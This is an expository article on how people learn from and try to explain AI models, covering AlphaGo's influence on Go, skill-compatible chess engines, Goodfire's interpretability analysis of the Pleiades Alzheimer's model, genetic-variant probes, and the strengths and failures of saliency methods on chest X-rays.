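Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. In 2016, AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, although teachers tell players to use this move only on the third or fourth. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalls in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move is now part of ordinary Go knowledge. Silver also says that the self-taught AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard human corner patterns during training, then replaced some with its own, which professionals now play.

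In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) measured the effect using more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move changed the chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. Human decisions became clearly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these became associated with better play. The researchers tested whether players had just memorised the programs' moves, and concluded that this could not explain the whole improvement.

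This is a better measure than agreement with one chosen move, and it covers real games. But every professional could study the programs at about the same time, so there was again no comparison group, and other changes in professional training could account for some of the improvement. The programs are still the most likely cause, because the change was abrupt and came after decades of records. It happened without anyone explaining the programs' parameters.

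How people use a program also affects what they learn. According to INSEAD Knowledge, chess learners who could ask an AI for help whenever they wanted learned less than half as much as those whose access the system regulated. The learners with unlimited access knew they were relying on it too much but kept using it more. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Much Can AI Improve Human Performance* reports that players who trained with chess computers were worse at spotting and exploiting human mistakes, because computers don't make the same ones.

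### Weaker engines that make better partners

Players often follow an engine's recommendation and then don't know how to continue. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built engines to avoid this. They define a strong player's move as interpretable if a weaker partner can find a good way to follow it up, whether or not the move is explained.

The weaker partner was Maia, a version of AlphaZero trained on human games to predict what people at a given level would play, which ordinary engines do badly. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues presented it in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Hamade and colleagues mostly used a Maia that imitates fairly weak online players, at about the 20th percentile.

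Researchers tested two kinds of team chess in which a strong engine played alongside Maia. In the first, a coin flip before every move decides which of the two plays it, and they cannot consult. In the second, called hand and brain, the strong engine names a type of piece and Maia chooses a move for a piece of that type. The opposing team paired an identical Maia with Leela, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero.

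One of the new engines looked two half-moves ahead, allowing for each possible result of the coin flips. Its team scored 66.5% against Leela's, with a draw counting as half a win. Another engine, made by adding a search procedure to Maia, scored about 60% at hand and brain. The first engine scored only 14% when it played alone against Leela in ordinary chess, and the second scored 0.5%. Weakness alone did not help, since a team with plain Maia in the strong engine's role lost to Leela's.

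Only part of this success came from being easier to follow. The engine that looked two half-moves ahead helped its partner, but it also set traps for the Maia on the other team. At hand and brain, the search engine's choice of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse than those Maia would have chosen freely. It seems to have won by leading the other team into bigger mistakes. A high score can therefore mean that a move confused an opponent, even if it didn't help the partner.

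The engines also did worse with partners they weren't designed for. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the standard Maia with 23 models that each imitated a particular person, the typical score of the two-half-move engine fell to 53.3%, although it still clearly beat Leela with 18 of them. When the partner was a weakened Stockfish, about as strong as Maia but with a very different style, engines designed for Maia lost. None of the partners were people, so it is unknown how well the engines would work with a human player.

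A 2026 *Nature* article, summarised in Briefly's *The hidden costs of 'helpful' AI*, draws on this experiment to argue that we should ask whether people can act productively on an AI's output rather than whether they understand it. The article adds that professionals in medicine, law and education keep changing their practices, so they also need room to innovate, which the chess experiment does not measure. The experiment also doesn't test whether the weaker partner can catch the stronger one's mistakes, which is the main reason a doctor might want an explanation. The senior engine was nearly always much stronger than Maia, and Maia never had to judge whether its partner had made a mistake.

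## A blood test for Alzheimer's disease reduced to eleven measurements

Chess players can learn from AlphaZero by studying its moves. Doctors have nothing similar to study in a diagnostic model that takes in millions of DNA fragments and outputs one probability, so learning from it requires examining its internal workings. Researchers tried this with Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente for detecting Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2025) introduced the model in *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* and reported high accuracy. According to the newsletter Decoding Bio's *BioByte 127*, they also noted that it was hard to tell which biological mechanisms were behind the predictions.

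This was a practical problem for Prima Mente, which had thousands of possible signals to investigate and limited laboratory time. It turned to Goodfire, which sells tools for examining neural networks. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* adds that Prima Mente wanted targets for new drugs and ideas for improving the model. The two companies published their results in January 2026, in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

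### What the model takes in

Dying cells release fragments of their DNA into the blood. Many of these fragments carry small chemical tags called methyl groups. The tags help control which genes are active, and their pattern differs between types of cell. Cells also wind their DNA around protein spools that protect it from being cut, so the lengths of the fragments reflect how the cell packed its DNA and how it died.

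Pleiades has 7 billion parameters. Its makers first trained it to predict the next token in a dataset of 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for either one letter of DNA or a methyl group. This taught it about DNA in general, without using any diagnoses. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente then trained a second network, the classifier, on DNA from the blood of 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had the disease, and the two groups were similar in age and sex. Pleiades turns each DNA fragment into a list of numbers. The classifier combines the lists for each region of the genome, then combines the regions into a prediction for the patient.

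The classifier learned from doctors' diagnoses, so agreeing with them can't show that it is better than doctors, though it does use information that no doctor could interpret unaided. Blood tests for the protein p-tau217 are a harder comparison, with AUROCs of about 0.95 in some studies.

### Signals the model holds and signals it uses

Goodfire first trained probes, like those McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, to find out what the numbers in Pleiades' last layer contained. The probes accurately recovered a fragment's methylation and length, but were less accurate about where in the genome it came from.

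A successful probe shows only that the model holds a signal. Suppose the last layer had two numbers, one for methylation and one for length, and the classifier multiplied the first by 0 and the second by 0.02. A probe would recover both signals perfectly, but changing the methylation number would not affect the diagnosis. This could easily happen in Pleiades, because it had to track methylation to predict the next token, whether or not methylation helps to detect Alzheimer's.

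To find out what the classifier used, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer. The autoencoder rebuilds each fragment's list of numbers from a few features, for example as 3 times one feature plus 0.5 times another. Goodfire trained it on the DNA fragments from Pleiades' original training data, so the features were not chosen for their connection to Alzheimer's.

The next step was gradient attribution, which estimates each feature's influence from how much the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. Researchers already used fragment lengths to look for cancer but had not systematically tried them for Alzheimer's.

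This is better evidence than a probe alone, but it has gaps. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, which may differ from the effect of removing a feature. A feature that correlates with length might also encode something else, such as the number of methyl groups, since longer fragments have room for more. The direct test is to remove the nine features and measure how much worse the diagnoses get. Goodfire reports that its researchers removed the main signals to look for weaker ones, but it doesn't discuss the result in the research post.

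Goodfire also found that Pleiades represents fragments of increasing length along a U-shaped curve. The curve's bend changes near 147 letters, the length of DNA wound around one spool, and near 167, which includes the stretch linking that spool to the next. Goodfire suggests that the model represents these lengths with extra precision. This may be true, but it would be unwise to rely on it, because the post describes the curve as bending least at 167 in one passage and most in another.

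### From 2,478 candidates to eleven

Goodfire then built a model that people could read. It chose seven statistics on fragment length, such as the average and the share of fragments below a certain length, and calculated each one for each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements.

Even if none of the 2,478 measurements were related to the disease, about 124 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Goodfire therefore drew 100 random samples from the training group, with some people appearing more than once in a sample and others not at all, and kept only the eleven measurements that its selection procedure picked in at least 90 of the samples. This removes measurements that depend on a few unusual people, but it can't remove a chance difference that runs through the whole group, because every sample comes from the same 81 people.

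The final model is a logistic regression, so eleven weights and a baseline describe it completely. The most common type of measurement among the eleven was the share of fragments too short to wrap fully around a spool. The regions came from both brain and immune cells, and some lie near genes already linked to Alzheimer's. A doctor could work out a patient's score on paper and see which measurement raised it most, but would not learn why short fragments in those regions accompany the disease. Goodfire says that finding out why requires laboratory experiments.

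Goodfire calls this process distillation, which usually means training a small model to reproduce a large model's outputs, then checking how often the two agree on new cases. Goodfire seems instead to have trained the regression on the patients' diagnoses, using what it had learned from Pleiades to choose the candidate measurements. It doesn't report whether the two models agree about individual patients. The regression is therefore best treated as a new readable model, like the pneumonia GAM, and not relied on to explain why Pleiades gave a particular patient a high score.

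Researchers didn't strictly need Pleiades to build the regression. Someone who had borrowed the idea of using fragment lengths from cancer research could have made something very similar. Goodfire makes a fairly modest claim for its method here, which is that it helps researchers decide which hypotheses to test first.

### Results on 25 new people

Goodfire tested the regression on 25 people from another group, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age, how they were diagnosed and possibly how their samples were handled. It used the same selection procedure to build models from methylation and from estimates of how much of the DNA came from each cell type. The 95% interval is the range of AUROCs reasonably compatible with the data.

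| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some signal, since its interval stays above 0.5. But the interval runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect, so 0.78 is weak evidence of how useful the test would be.

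The differences between the models are even less certain. Suppose 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's and 13 did not, giving 156 pairs. The improvement from 0.78 to 0.84 would amount to about nine pairs. Moving one patient from the bottom of the ranking to the top could change as many as 13, so one person could account for the whole benefit of adding methylation and cell type.

Other studies of methylation in blood DNA have had conflicting results. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) compared 35 patients with 35 healthy people and found 102 positions in the genome where methylation was associated with the disease. *Plasma cell-free DNA methylation marks for episodic memory impairment* (2020) found no significant markers of memory problems in pairs of Finnish twins, and the amount of DNA varied widely from person to person. A difference between group averages may be of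 little use for diagnosing new patients, so the first study doesn't contradict Goodfire's 0.55. But given that study's findings, it is too early to dismiss methylation on the basis of 25 people.

Goodfire also tried its final classifier on a Parkinson's dataset, where the AUROC was 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's and could help tell the two diseases apart. But the classifier might fail on samples from a new source, whatever the disease. The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so people with Parkinson's and healthy people in that dataset could all have scored as high as Alzheimer's patients. A test with both diseases in the same dataset would settle this.

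### How much accuracy the simple version lost

We don't know how much accuracy was lost by making the model readable, because Goodfire gives no score for the full Pleiades classifier on the 25 test patients. Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* has the closest figure, an AUROC of 0.82 from the original Pleiades paper, which it compares with the combined simple model's 0.84. That comparison is unreliable because the 0.82 doesn't come from the same 25 people. If Pleiades would score 0.95 on them, the simple model is much less accurate. But the simple model is quite possibly better, as it would be if Pleiades scored 0.70, since a large network trained on 81 people can easily learn quirks of that group.

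The biotechnology magazine GEN gives higher figures for Pleiades, with an 89% "success rate" for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's together, and 97% when the model is combined with protein markers such as p-tau217. A success rate is not an AUROC, and these figures cover two diseases, so they can't replace the missing score either. Even with that score, the difference between the two models would have to be very large for anyone to be confident of it, because the comparison would rest on only 25 people.

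### Disease or sample handling

Fragment length is a worrying signal to depend on because it can also reflect what happened to the blood after it left the patient. If a tube stands too long before processing, white blood cells die and release their own DNA into the sample. *Scaling Pleiades*, a promotional article by Prima Mente's computing supplier, Nebius, acknowledges that even samples from the same tissue can behave differently depending on how they are handled. If clinics had processed patients' blood more slowly than healthy volunteers' blood, a model could learn to detect the delay, a shortcut like relying on the hospital's label on an X-ray. Fragment length would be visible in the regression, but no one would recognise that it reflected the delay.

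Goodfire tried to reduce this risk by replacing each measurement with its rank among the 354 regions in the same person. If handling shortened every fragment by ten letters, the regions' ranks for average length would stay the same. Their ranks for the share of short fragments could still change, because regions with many fragments just above the cut-off would gain the most. Extra DNA from white blood cells could change both sets of ranks if it affected some regions more than others. The test on OPTIMA is better protection, since a quirk of the first group's samples shouldn't help in the second. That protection would fail only if both studies had handled patients' and volunteers' blood differently in the same way. Goodfire lists such confounders as a limitation.

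The Alzheimer's result has not been through a larger retest like the one that eliminated four of Delavari's nine retinal features. Goodfire said in January 2026 that validation in larger groups was under way, and its customer page says publication of the experiments is "forthcoming." A 2026 conference paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, gives no score for Alzheimer's in its abstract. According to GEN, Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study called SANDBOX at 15 sites in the UK. That study could eventually provide much better evidence about the full model, but the eleven measurements would need their own test.

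Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. The research post calls the work an early proof of concept, which fits the evidence. But *Life Sciences*, Goodfire's page for potential customers, calls it the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model.

### Genetic variants and Evo 2

A second medical project avoids the problem of small samples. Genetic tests often find variants, or changes in a patient's DNA, whose effects on health are unknown. *EVEE* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to recognise harmful variants from the internal activity of Evo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DNA from all kinds of living things. The probe compares Evo 2's activity on the normal sequence with its activity on the altered one. On 839,000 variants from the public database ClinVar, its AUROC was 0.997.

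That number may make the task look easier than it is. *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions* (Lu, Lin and Brandes, 2026) found that recent genome-wide models had inflated scores because harmful variants are much more common in some parts of the genome than in others. Suppose 90% of 1,000 variants in one category are harmful, and 1% of 1,000 in another. A model that used only the category would have an AUROC of about 0.95, but it would be useless for choosing between two variants in the same category. Pearce and colleagues say their probe also outperforms competing methods within categories, which is the more relevant comparison.

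The project's explanations come from a separate set of probes that predict known biological features, such as the places where cells cut and rejoin genetic messages. The researchers measure how much a variant changes each prediction, and a language model writes an explanation from the results. Another language model gave the explanations for 154 well-studied variants an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the probes' results.

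Pearce and colleagues conclude that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. Their method adds explanations without lowering the AUROC, but only because the probe that scores a variant's harmfulness doesn't depend on the probes behind the explanation. An explanation could therefore correctly report that a variant disrupts a cutting site while the harmfulness score depended on something else. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* also acknowledges that these probes can reveal only mechanisms people already know, and suggests sparse autoencoders for finding others.

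AVI, a variant score described by Switzerland Omics (2026), ties the explanation more closely to the prediction. It includes a weighted sum of 16 biological features, so a geneticist can see how much each one contributed. One set of weights is the same for every variant, but a neural network generates a second set for each new variant. The geneticist can read the second set but can't see how the network arrived at it.

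## What heat maps and feature scores show and miss on chest X-rays

A network that reads chest X-rays takes pixels as input rather than named features like AVI's 16, so people who want to know what it relied on usually use post hoc methods such as heat maps. COVID-19 provided a practical test of those methods. Early in the pandemic, research groups reported networks that detected the disease on X-rays with very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated what such networks had learned.

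Few X-rays of the new disease existed, so the groups used images of infected patients from one source and uninfected people from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, predicted the disease perfectly.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way on two collections. The first combined 408 images from scientific papers and websites, which supplied the COVID-19 cases, with 112,120 images from a single American hospital. The second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 COVID-19 images from several hospitals and 96,270 others from one hospital. They tested each network on new images from its own collection and on images from the other one. DeGrave and colleagues give these AUROCs:

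| Training images | Same collection | Other collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed sources | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives 0.5, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the second lost about 60%. The team had expected the Spanish images to be safer because they came from similar places.

Differences between the patients could also have caused the fall in performance. Images in scientific papers probably show unusually clear cases, whereas many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps no visible signs. But performance still fell when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, and when it used simpler networks. Shortcuts were therefore the most likely cause, and the team used explanation tools to identify them.

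### How the common methods work

The simplest heat map shows the gradient at each pixel, which is how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. DeGrave and colleagues used a more elaborate version called Expected Gradients. It blends an uninfected person's X-ray gradually into the patient's, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the difference in brightness between the two images. It then repeats this with other uninfected people's X-rays and averages the results:

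score of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (gradient at pixel i)

Here xᵢ is the pixel's brightness in the patient's image and x′ᵢ is its brightness in the comparison image. If these are 0.8 and 0.2 and the average gradient is 0.5, the score is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.3. A pixel that is equally bright in both images scores zero, even if changing it would alter the output. With a single comparison image, the method is Integrated Gradients, one of the methods covered by Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

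Grad-CAM works with larger areas. The last pattern-detecting layer of an image network records how strongly each of many patterns appears in each cell of a coarse grid. Grad-CAM weights each pattern by its average gradient over the grid, adds up the weighted patterns in each cell, and sets negative totals to zero. A pattern with a strength of 3 in one cell and a weight of 0.2 adds 0.6 to that cell's total. The grid is often only 7 by 7, so one cell can cover several centimetres of the chest. The smooth patches of colour in the finished map come from stretching this grid to the size of the X-ray.

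LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works without access to the network's insides. It divides the image into pieces, hides random sets of them and records the network's output each time. It then fits a linear model to the results, counting altered images more heavily the closer they are to the original. Each piece's score is its weight in the linear model. This model approximates the network only near this one image, so it may be quite wrong about the next patient. The scores also depend on how the program divides the image. Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues found that LIME's default settings were not enough to give stable explanations of pathology images.

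SHAP calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. It adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the prediction, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. Ten image regions can be added in about 3.6 million orders, so in practice programs estimate the average from a sample or use a faster approximation.

Suppose a patient has two findings, A and B. The model gives a risk of 10% to someone with neither, and raises it to 50% only when both are present. If SHAP adds A first, A changes nothing and B adds 40 points. If it adds B first, A gets the 40 points. Each finding therefore scores 20 on average, although removing either one would remove all 40. Two quite different models would produce the same scores:

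| Model | Neither | A only | B only | Both | SHAP scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs both findings | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 20 and 20 |
| Adds the findings up | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20 and 20 |
| Needs only one finding | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20 and 20 |

The risk would fall to 30% without A only for the model in the middle row, though a doctor who sees "A: 20 points" might expect that of any of them. If A is a cloudy lung and B is a hospital's label, the networks in the top and bottom rows have the same scores but make different mistakes. The top one would never detect the disease at a hospital without the label. The bottom one would detect every cloudy lung but also flag healthy people at the hospital with the label.

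For the model that needs both findings, LIME would give each finding between 20 and 40 points, depending on how heavily it weights cases close to the patient's. A score of 40 correctly predicts the risk when one finding is absent, but it implies a risk of −30% when both are absent.

Counterfactual images show how an X-ray would have to differ for the AI's output to change. DeGrave and colleagues trained one network to make uninfected people's X-rays look like those of COVID-19 patients, and another to do the reverse. They trained two more to tell the altered images from real ones, which forced the alterations to be realistic. Each alteration also had to be reversible, so the networks could not simply replace one patient with another.

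This method highlights differences between the two groups of images, whether or not the COVID-19 classifier uses them. The team therefore gave the altered images to the classifiers, which reliably changed their output to match. The alterations together were enough to change the prediction, but this test doesn't show which of them mattered.

### What the tools found in the COVID-19 networks

The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows that authors had added for publication, the edges of the image, the heart's outline and the diaphragm. Radiologists don't normally use any of these to look for COVID-19. The counterfactual images were consistent with the maps. The program made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed side markers and changed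 the brightness of the borders.

The most convincing evidence came from editing X-rays by hand. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's image. The network's output for the uninfected patient rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log-odds, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. For the infected patient, it fell from 10.00 to 4.37, or from 99.995% to 98.7%. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. None lowered the infected patient's score as much as the marker swap did, and only about four raised the uninfected patient's score more.

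In another image, the team moved an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 images. The network's output rose from about 0.0013% to 0.8%. It would still have classified this patient correctly, so the shoulders affected the output much less than the marker did.

Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals, so a test on outside images can miss them. In the Spanish collection, the X-ray beam had entered from the front of the body in 58% of COVID-19 images and only 5% of the others. A rule that used only the beam's direction would have an AUROC of about 0.77 there. The network trained on the mixed sources probably didn't get its 0.76 this way, because the pattern was reversed in its training images (26% of COVID-19 images against 40% of the others). But the patient's position differed between COVID-19 images and the others in the same way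 in both collections. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease.

Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* adds that the team examined hundreds of networks, because chance events in training can lead otherwise identical networks to learn different things. These errors probably harmed few patients. According to the Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the faulty models, but it is unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

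### Heat maps of networks that know nothing

DeGrave's team checked its heat maps by editing the X-rays. Many people who use such maps don't check them this way, and some of the maps would fail a much easier test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so if its heat map looks the same as before, the map can't have been showing what the network had learned.

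Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the researchers destroyed parts of the network. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was destroyed. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's. Both methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any network.

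Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and a person could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation. The medical equivalent would be a heat map that stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

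With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The shape remains because the method multiplies the gradient by the brightness of the image. Expected Gradients includes a similar multiplication, so a bright metal letter on a dark background could stand out in one of DeGrave's heat maps even if the network hardly used it. This is why the marker swaps were necessary.

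*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the result depends on the images. If a picture shows one object on a plain background, a good map of the trained network and a map of the random one may both highlight it, since there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the right object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a random one.

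The objection shows that a method can fail the original test and still be useful in some settings. But a hospital can't arrange for its X-rays to contain two clearly separate objects. Passing the test also proves little, because a map could change completely when the weights change and still explain the trained network poorly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a minimum that even the most naive method should meet.

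### Comparing heat maps with experts' marks

A more demanding test is whether a heat map highlights the place where a radiologist sees the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten common findings, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. According to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, every method located the findings less well than the radiologists did. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM fell furthest short on small or complex-shaped findings, as one would expect from its coarse grid. It did better when the network was more confident, so its maps were least reliable in the doubtful cases where a doctor would most want them. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* quotes the team's conclusion that the maps are "not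 yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

When a heat map doesn't match radiologists' marks, the method may have misrepresented what the network used, or it may have correctly shown that the network relied on something outside the lesion. Comparing the map with the marks can't determine which happened.

*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) measured separately how well networks detected cancer and how closely their heat maps matched the tumour. Da Silva trained three networks to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using 220,026 small images of tissue. The best network had an AUROC of 0.987. On 2,847 images in which pathologists had outlined the tumour, da Silva divided the area shared by the map and the outline by the area covered by either. Two equal areas that share two thirds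 of their surface score 0.5.

Da Silva measured faithfulness by covering the highest-scoring pixels in 100 steps and averaging the fall in the network's output. A score of 0.61 means an average fall of 61 percentage points. The table shows overlap for the best network and average faithfulness across all three.

| Method | Overlap with pathologists | Faithfulness | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
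| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three divisions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME on square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that weights each cell separately, matched the pathologists best, but SHAP described the network most faithfully. A hospital that chose the map its pathologists found most sensible would therefore not have chosen the most faithful one. SHAP is also slow. Explaining all 10,000 to 50,000 of these small images in a single slide would take 39 to 197 hours.

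The methods also produced different maps. Assuming two maps highlight equal areas, they shared between 52% and 71% of those areas, depending on the pair. Da Silva finds the upper end of this range reassuring and suggests showing pathologists the regions on which at least two good methods agree. This would remove some errors that only one method makes. But agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the methods could highlight the same large, dark cell nuclei just because they stand out in the image.

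LIME worked especially poorly on images that were entirely tumour, giving every piece a low score. Hiding one piece left plenty of tumour to detect, so the output hardly changed, as with the model that needs only one finding. Any test that hides one region at a time has the same problem, including tests for shortcuts. If an X-ray has two hospital labels, covering just one might not change the output of a model that relies on them.

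Da Silva also found that better networks had maps closer to the pathologists' outlines, and took this as indirect evidence that they had learned relevant features rather than shortcuts. The evidence is weak because it comes from only three networks. The overlap scores also left out every image the network got wrong, so they don't show what a map looks like when a doctor needs to be warned of an error.

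### Where a network responds, and to what

Even a perfectly faithful heat map leaves out most of what a doctor would want to know. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) repeats a common criticism that a heat map can show which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model detected there. Colour over the left lung could mean the network detected pneumonia, a chest drain that treats a known condition, or the grain of a particular scanner. Delavari's team had the same difficulty with its heat maps of retinas.

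Some shortcuts have no location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined four collections of COVID-19 X-rays with networks that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness. If a network that detects only sharpness can separate infected from uninfected patients, sharpness is a possible shortcut. By this test, both sharpness and contrast were possible shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection. A classifier could use the sharpness of the ribs and lungs, and its heat map would then highlight the ribs and lungs, the same areas a radiologist would hope to see highlighted. The other three collections showed neither problem, but one of them was the source of DeGrave's Spanish COVID-19 images, which had other problems. This approach finds only the shortcuts that somebody has thought to build a detector for.

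Covering part of the image tests more directly whether a network relies on the lungs. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, also the source of DeGrave's uninfected Spanish patients. They trained networks to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, then tested them with either the lungs or everything else blacked out. For all five conditions, the networks did better with the lungs blacked out than with only the lungs visible.

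Some of the remaining signal was legitimate, since an enlarged heart lies outside the lungs and fluid can collect just beyond their outline. The outline of the blacked-out area also revealed the shape of the lungs. Sourget and colleagues therefore covered a whole rectangle around the lungs and trained new networks on what was left. These still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, while a model given only the patient's sex, year of birth and the direction of the beam reached 0.60. It is hard to see how pneumonia itself could be visible in those images.

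The same experiment gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc. The AUROC was 0.78 for networks that saw only the disc, and close to chance for those that saw everything except the disc. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc only in images from one group of patients, the AUROC changed sharply and in one test reached 1. The networks were responding to the size of the visible area, which alone doesn't indicate glaucoma.

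### When a model may see more than the expert

Developers often test heat maps by asking experts whether they are plausible. For *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps, all from X-rays that the network had classified correctly. They rated the maps an average of 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility and judged that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest. In 9% of the maps, they also saw signs that the network was responding to something irrelevant.

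People often check explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 15 had checked the results in this way. Eight had either assumed faithfulness or not checked it. Only ten had chosen their method because rigorous research supported it, while 18 cited ease of use or good documentation.

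An expert's approval of a heat map is reasonable evidence when the network is supposed to do what the expert does, but poor evidence when the network may be better. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* describes a network that beat human readers at detecting COVID-19. It detected the disease in 17 of 38 X-rays that a radiologist had originally read as normal, although a laboratory test had confirmed that the patients were infected. Most of the radiologists in the study couldn't find the disease in these images either, so they had nothing to outline that a heat map could have matched.

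If the network had found a faint sign of infection, a faithful map would have highlighted a place that looked healthy to the radiologists, and they would have rejected it. If it had relied on a shortcut, a faithful map might have looked just as strange. The network's success on those 17 images doesn't show which it did, because a shortcut could also detect patients whose lungs look normal, and experts' opinion of the map can't show it either. Ophthalmologists would also have rejected maps from the retinal networks that detect a patient's sex, because they didn't know there was anything to see.

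*Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes another ability of this kind that developers neither intended nor expected. Networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy. A diagnostic network could use this information without leaving any sign on a heat map that a radiologist would recognise.

Experiments and outcomes are better tests than plausibility. Researchers could swap the markers and borders on the 17 patients' X-rays to see whether the output changed, then try the network at hospitals that take every X-ray the same way. If it still found infections that radiologists had missed, without also flagging many uninfected people, the signal would probably be real even if nobody could see it. Experts' marks also contain errors. Da Silva cites studies in which experienced pathologists disagreed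 on more than 20% of identical slides, so a map that matched one pathologist perfectly would sometimes contradict another.

### Finding patterns across many images

The best defence of these tools is that they help audit a model, even though they can't justify a single diagnosis. "Problems only become clear once you look at many images," Joseph Janizek, who led the COVID-19 study with Alex DeGrave, told the Allen School. Colour on a side marker in one map might be an accident, but if the marker lights up in hundreds of X-rays, an investigator has good reason to test whether the model relies on it.

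Looking at many images helps when the heat maps' errors vary, because such errors tend to cancel out, but not when a method makes the same error every time. Guided Backpropagation, for example, might trace the ribs in a thousand X-rays regardless of what the network had learned.

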